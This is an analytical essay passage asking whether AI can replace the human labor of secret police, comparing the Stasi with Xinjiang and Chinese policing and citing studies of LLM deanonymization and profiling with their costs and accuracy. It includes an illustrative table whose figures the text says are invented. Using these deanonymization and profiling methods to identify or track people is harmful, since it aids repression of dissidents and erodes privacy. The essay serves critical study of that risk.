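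In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if a new technology made it easy for one person to destroy a city, states might have to watch everybody closely enough to stop an attack in preparation. In his illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and passes suspicious scenes to human officers, who decide what to do, so AI does not replace all the watchers. Bostrom uses 140 dollars per person per year as an example of an affordable price, which would come to about 2.2 billion dollars a year for a country of 16 million people. He acknowledges that such surveillance could also help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

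### Replacing watchers and replacing enforcers

A dictatorship that automates its surveillance still needs soldiers, police and prison guards, who may refuse orders. In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that this need restrains today's autocrats, because there are limits to how inhumane most people are willing to be. AI could remove that restraint, so Amodei worries about autonomous weapons as well as surveillance.

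Russell also treats surveillance and the use of force separately. Later in the same chapter, he discusses weapons that find and kill people without human intervention. Their users could target people by age, gender or skin color, or target particular individuals through facial recognition. Someone could accept Russell's account of the automated Stasi and still doubt that a state will be able to replace its police.

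*Zersetzung* falls between watching and enforcement. The automated blackmail that Russell describes could do some of this work by message, without the accomplices that the Stasi needed close to its targets. However, Florath reports that the Stasi's coerced informers were unreliable, so blackmail may be better at making people stop doing something than at winning their cooperation.

East Germany is a poor test of whether enforcers would refuse orders to shoot, because the leaders never gave such an order in the autumn of 1989. Machines that always obeyed would have mattered only if the leaders had been willing to use them. Several of the leaders' reasons for holding back, such as their debts to the West and the loss of Soviet support, had nothing to do with whether their forces would obey.

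### Was labor what limited the Stasi?

Labor limited how many people the Stasi could watch, as the unopened mail in Erfurt and the refused wiretaps show. *The Stasi and the HV A* (Spiekermann 2014) quotes a former Stasi officer as saying of modern electronic surveillance, "for us, this would have been a dream come true."

But the Stasi had enough people to watch the opponents it knew about. To watch all 2,500 activists in its June 1989 report around the clock, with one person watching each at a time, it would have needed 10,500 people, fewer than one in eight of its employees. Watching only the hard core of 60 would have taken about 250. The Stasi also had labor to spare for weak suspicions. It recruited informers to report on Garton Ash, then an Oxford graduate student living in East Berlin, because it thought he might be a spy. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, the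 Stasi found no British spies, probably because there were none.

The shortage of labor mattered more for finding opponents the Stasi did not already know. Automated listening might have identified the graffiti painter in Dabel, for example, if a neighbor had mentioned the name on the telephone. It would have been less useful against the Leipzig marchers of October 1989, because most of them had no plans to march until that autumn.

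Comparisons with other secret police forces also suggest that staff numbers were not decisive. In 1990 the Soviet KGB had one employee for every 595 citizens, according to Jedlitschka, while the Stasi had one for every 176 inhabitants in 1989. The Stasi had more than three times as many employees per person, yet the SED lost power about two years before the Soviet Communist Party did. The Gestapo had even fewer employees per person than the KGB. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the services had different tasks and their countries differed in many other ways.

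Caplan's distinction between staying in power and transforming people helps explain this. To stay in power, the SED had to keep the organized opposition small, which did not require watching everyone. A government that wanted to detect every disloyal remark and correct every citizen's behavior would need far more watchers than any country could supply. A shortage of labor prevented this more ambitious control, but it does not explain why the SED fell.

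## Whether AI surveillance replaces human labor and secures control

By 2026, AI could do much of the reading and listening that the Stasi needed people for, for a few dollars per person. But a state must also collect the material, decide whom to suspect and act on those decisions, and in China millions of people still do that work.

### Collecting and interpreting

Machines now do much of the collecting, but officials have still had to enter a lot of information by hand. In Xinjiang, in western China, the government has by credible estimates held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps. Police there use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* analyzes the code of the app that connects officers to it. The platform automatically receives data from cameras, checkpoints,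 phones and gas stations, and tracks electricity use. Officials had to type in many other details, including people's height, blood type, bank account and religious status, often during home visits.

AI has since made the most progress in interpreting information. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether a language model with web access could identify the people behind online pseudonyms. They chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details and gave the model a summary of what each person had written. It named 226 of them correctly (67 percent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between 1 and 4 dollars and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours. The models used the same clues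 a skilled investigator would notice, so the main advance was the lower cost.

In *Profiling for Pennies* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent profile 30 consenting computer scientists from public sources, giving it only each person's name and employer. The most accurate version produced about 96 statements per person, 93 percent of them correct, for under 3 dollars. Human experts found about 15 facts per person and made no mistakes. They were also slightly faster, taking 18 minutes to the agent's 21.

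Models can also infer things that people never state. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers traits such as age, income and occupation from ordinary posts. The system was right about 85 percent of the time on two test collections. It cited supporting evidence for over 98 percent of its predictions, which would let an officer check them quickly.

At 3 dollars each, one profile of every East German would have cost 48 million dollars, about 2 percent of the yearly budget that Bostrom's example of an affordable price implies. This estimate is rough. Continuous monitoring would cost more than a single profile, and both the scientists and the Hacker News users were easier to find than most people. But a secret police with access to private messages would have more information than the researchers had.

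People who write little are much harder to identify. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's film discussions into two sets and had a model match the sets up again. At a setting where 90 percent of its matches were correct, the model found 48 percent of the users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both sets, but only 3 percent of those who had mentioned just one.

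Chinese police are also buying tools for speech and video. A director at the company iFlytek said that its software could help officers analyze emergency calls and infer whether a caller was describing a crime in a roundabout way, and that its speech model handled 202 Chinese dialects, according to The New York Times' *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream*. These are a vendor's claims, but the Stasi had only human listeners for such work. Local police are upgrading their camera networks with AI that can search footage from a written description and send alerts about certain behavior, according to AI Directory's *China upgrades surveillance network newer AI tools*, which summarizes a Financial Times investigation. Chinese police had long collected far more data than they could process, according to netaskari's *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, and these tools address that problem.

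### Deciding and acting

The Xinjiang platform automated few difficult judgments when Human Rights Watch examined it. Much of it seemed to run on simple rules, such as alerting officers if the person driving a car was not its registered owner so that they could investigate. It also flagged people who used an unusual amount of electricity, whose phones had gone "off-grid" or who were related to someone with a new phone number. An official then had to question the person, choose an explanation from a menu and report whether the police should investigate further.

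Today's language models could make more of these judgments, and a state could still require a person to approve them. Futian, a district of Shenzhen, has 70 AI systems, which it calls public servants, to help with tasks such as sorting residents' requests and drafting documents. According to Sixth Tone, the district's rules require a human supervisor for each system, and officials say the systems are meant to assist staff, not replace them. But a researcher quoted in Global Times' *Humanoid robots and DeepSeek AI employees deployed in Shenzhen* said that AI and robots could partially replace human labor in local government.

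A supervisor who approves whatever the software recommends provides little oversight. Sania and colleagues compared six systems and found that weak compliance by users, one of several features that enabled authoritarian practices, can nullify human oversight. In Xinjiang, officials had strong reasons to go along with the platform, because the app scored their performance and the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal.

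Acting on the decisions took the most people. From 2014 on, Xinjiang sent 200,000 cadres from government offices and state companies to visit and monitor residents. If all of them served at the same time, there was one for every 65 of the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims. Human Rights Watch quoted an official who said colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the platform that their eyes were red. The organization expected the authorities to automate some of the data collection, but doubted that they could sustain so many labor-intensive investigations.

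Some of the enforcement was already automatic. After his release from detention, a man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at the entrance to a shopping mall, and police advised him to stay away from public places. He then set off a second alarm at a checkpoint. The alarms and a few short conversations with police were enough to keep him at home for weeks without a guard.

### Has technology replaced people in China?

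China's main domestic security agency probably has about 100,000 agents, according to The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024). That is one for every 14,000 people, while the Stasi had one employee for every 176. At the Stasi's ratio, China would need 8.4 million.

Technology explains only part of this difference. The political scientist Minxin Pei studied Chinese surveillance through local yearbooks and gazetteers, and the publisher's summary of Pei (2023), *The Sentinel State*, describes that surveillance as "above all a labor-intensive project". In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei says the secret police is small because the Communist Party spreads the work among other agencies, universities, neighborhood committees and state-owned companies. China also has about 2 million uniformed police.

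Pei estimates that ordinary informants make up between 0.7 and 1.1 percent of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, most of them unpaid. In East Germany in 1989, registered informers made up at most 1.2 percent. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Pei's estimate excludes specialized informants recruited by the police and the Stasi's total excludes contact persons. Still, China seems to use a similar share of its population as informers, despite having far better technology.

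Pei also estimates that two mass surveillance programs have between 7.3 and 12.7 million people on their lists. Local officials and informants do most of the checking on where these people are, because targets can avoid the technology by wearing a mask or leaving their phone at home. Around politically sensitive dates, the authorities sometimes assign five people to watch one important target, about as many as round-the-clock watching would take without any technology. Giving everyone on the lists such a team would take at least 36 million people.

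The best evidence that AI has saved labor comes from police hiring. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that Chinese police departments hired significantly fewer officers in the year after they bought facial-recognition AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duties. This suggests that the software replaced some patrols but required people to analyze its output. The study counts new police officers, not informants or neighborhood workers, so it does not show whether the total number of people doing surveillance fell.

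Pei's estimates and this study predate the spread of language models in Chinese policing. ASPI's *The Party’s AI* (2025) reports that the Communist Party is using such models to automate censorship, enhance surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that the police are exploring the Chinese model DeepSeek for data analysis and report writing. These tools could do much of the desk work that facial recognition created.

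AI tools are less likely to replace the people on the street, whom the government wants to keep involved. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes projects that use AI to improve the flow of information between the government and grid workers, each responsible for a small area. The projects fit Xi Jinping's revival of a Mao-era policy of enlisting ordinary citizens to settle conflicts locally. Here AI makes human watchers more useful, which gives the state a reason to keep them.

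AI can cheaply do most of the watchers' work of interpreting information and some of their work of collecting it, but not yet their work of visiting, following and detaining people.

### Facial recognition and protest

Russell also assumes that a state that can watch everyone can control everyone. Beraja and colleagues made a rare attempt to measure whether AI surveillance reduces protest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

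Simply comparing unrest in places with more and less police AI would have been misleading, because local governments buy more AI after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised AI purchases the next quarter by about 0.2 standard deviations. The weather affects how likely people are to protest, but the police can't influence it, so the economists tested whether weather that favored unrest had less effect where the police had already bought more AI.

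A one-standard-deviation increase in facial-recognition AI reduced the effect of such weather on unrest by a quarter. When the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, a similar increase in the combination reduced it by at least half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, which suggests that the software's ability to interpret the footage mattered. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

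The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is only weakly significant. The police also chose where to buy AI, so places with a lot of it may have differed in ways the study did not capture. Even if the estimate is accurate, three-quarters of the weather's effect remained after a substantial increase in AI. That reduction is a real gain for the government, but far from preventing nearly all independent political activity. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

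### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that predictive surveillance has a weakness that better engineering will not remove. Software that estimates how dangerous people are needs a threshold above which it flags them. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more harmless people, whose treatment can provoke a backlash. This trade-off, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma, is worst when real opponents are rare.

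Suppose a country of 16 million has 10,000 opponents, and its software flags 99 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. The software would flag 9,900 opponents and 159,900 harmless people, or about 16 harmless people for each opponent. The table compares this with a stricter threshold, which flags half the opponents and one in 10,000 of the others, and with two versions of a second check by AI. All the numbers are invented.

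| Method | Opponents flagged | Opponents missed | Harmless people flagged | Opponents as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 9,900 | 100 | 159,900 | 6% |
| High threshold | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,599 | 76% |
| Low threshold, then a second check that clears 99% of the harmless | 9,801 | 199 | 1,599 | 86% |
| Low threshold, then a second check that clears 50% of the harmless | 9,801 | 199 | 79,950 | 11% |

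With the low threshold alone, the secret police would have 169,800 people to investigate, nearly two for every Stasi employee. AI could do this work too. At 3 dollars a person, checking everyone flagged a second time would cost about half a million dollars. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, it solves most of the problem, as the third row shows.

There is some evidence for this reply. When Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, a quick search found 4 percent of the true matches at a setting where 99 percent of its answers were correct. Having a language model examine the leading candidates raised this to 45 percent. But in another test, they calculated that if only one in 10,000 of the people they searched for had a match, the system could find only about 9 percent of the true matches while keeping 90 percent of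 its answers correct. That is impressive for such a hard task, as Lermen and colleagues say, but a secret police that missed 91 percent of its opponents would not have total control.

A second check is also less useful if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Both systems may mistake someone who jokes about the leader in private messages for an opponent, because both analyze the same messages. The last row of the table shows the result if the second check clears only half of the harmless people.

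Political predictions are also much harder to check. Researchers can look up who owns an online account, but there is no such record of who is truly an opponent. If the police detain someone who has done nothing yet, they never learn what that person would have done. Some people do not know in advance what they will do, as was true of most of the Leipzig marchers in 1989.

People also adapt to surveillance, for example by using coded language or moving to private chats. Beijing judges local officials on stability, which gives them reason to manipulate the figures. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China therefore swings between tightening control and abruptly loosening it, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their example is the end of the "zero covid" policy in December 2022, after nationwide protests against lockdowns. The protests show that overly broad control can provoke a backlash,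 but the lockdowns applied to whole populations, so they are weak evidence about errors in predicting who is dangerous.

The dilemma also depends on how willing a government is to punish harmless people. In Xinjiang, official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the authorities detained people for having WhatsApp on their phones. They evidently accepted very many false positives, at least among a minority that could not easily resist. A government could also keep the threshold low by using milder measures, such as a warning message or a blocked promotion, which are less likely to provoke protest than arrests. *Zersetzung* took a lot of labor, but if AI made such measures much less laborious, a government might not need to know exactly who its opponents were.

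### The dispute in the United States

Democracies have also collected more information than they could interpret. In 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures revealed how much data the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting. James Ball, a journalist who worked on the Guardian's reporting of the disclosures, recalls in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026) that the agency had spent billions of dollars but struggled to show Congress any successes. Its one clear result was detecting an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. Ball attributes this to the NSA collecting more than it could analyze, a limit he says AI has now removed. But the NSA may also have found little because there was little to find, as with the Stasi's search for British spies.

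Ball imagines federal agents using AI personas to join protesters' private chat groups, matching the members to data that agencies have legally bought, and preparing to arrest them before a march begins. Ball argues that all the technology for this exists, so whether it happens now depends on policy and budgets. Its legality is disputed, because an administration could at least argue in court that existing laws allow it.

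A government also wouldn't need to build one central system like Xinjiang's. Sania and colleagues studied Flock Safety's license-plate cameras in the United States and found that fragmented systems can escape oversight because they spread responsibility among so many parties. The main protection against such surveillance used to be that nobody had time to look at all the data. Without that protection, Americans depend more on legal limits and on whether courts and legislators enforce them.
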